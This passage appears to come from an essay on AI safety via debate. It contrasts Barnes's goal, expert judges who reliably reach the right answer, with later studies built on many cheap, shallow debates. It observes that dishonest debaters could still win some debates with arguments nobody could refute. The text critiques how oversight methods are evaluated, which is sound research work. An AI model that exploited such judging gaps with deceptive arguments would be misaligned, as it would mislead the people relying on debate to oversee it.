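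Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges very reliably reach the right answer. Most later studies have tested whether debate beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin. That requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. A method could pass such a test by raising accuracy from 60% to 70%, even if dishonest debaters won the other 30% of debates with arguments nobody could refute.
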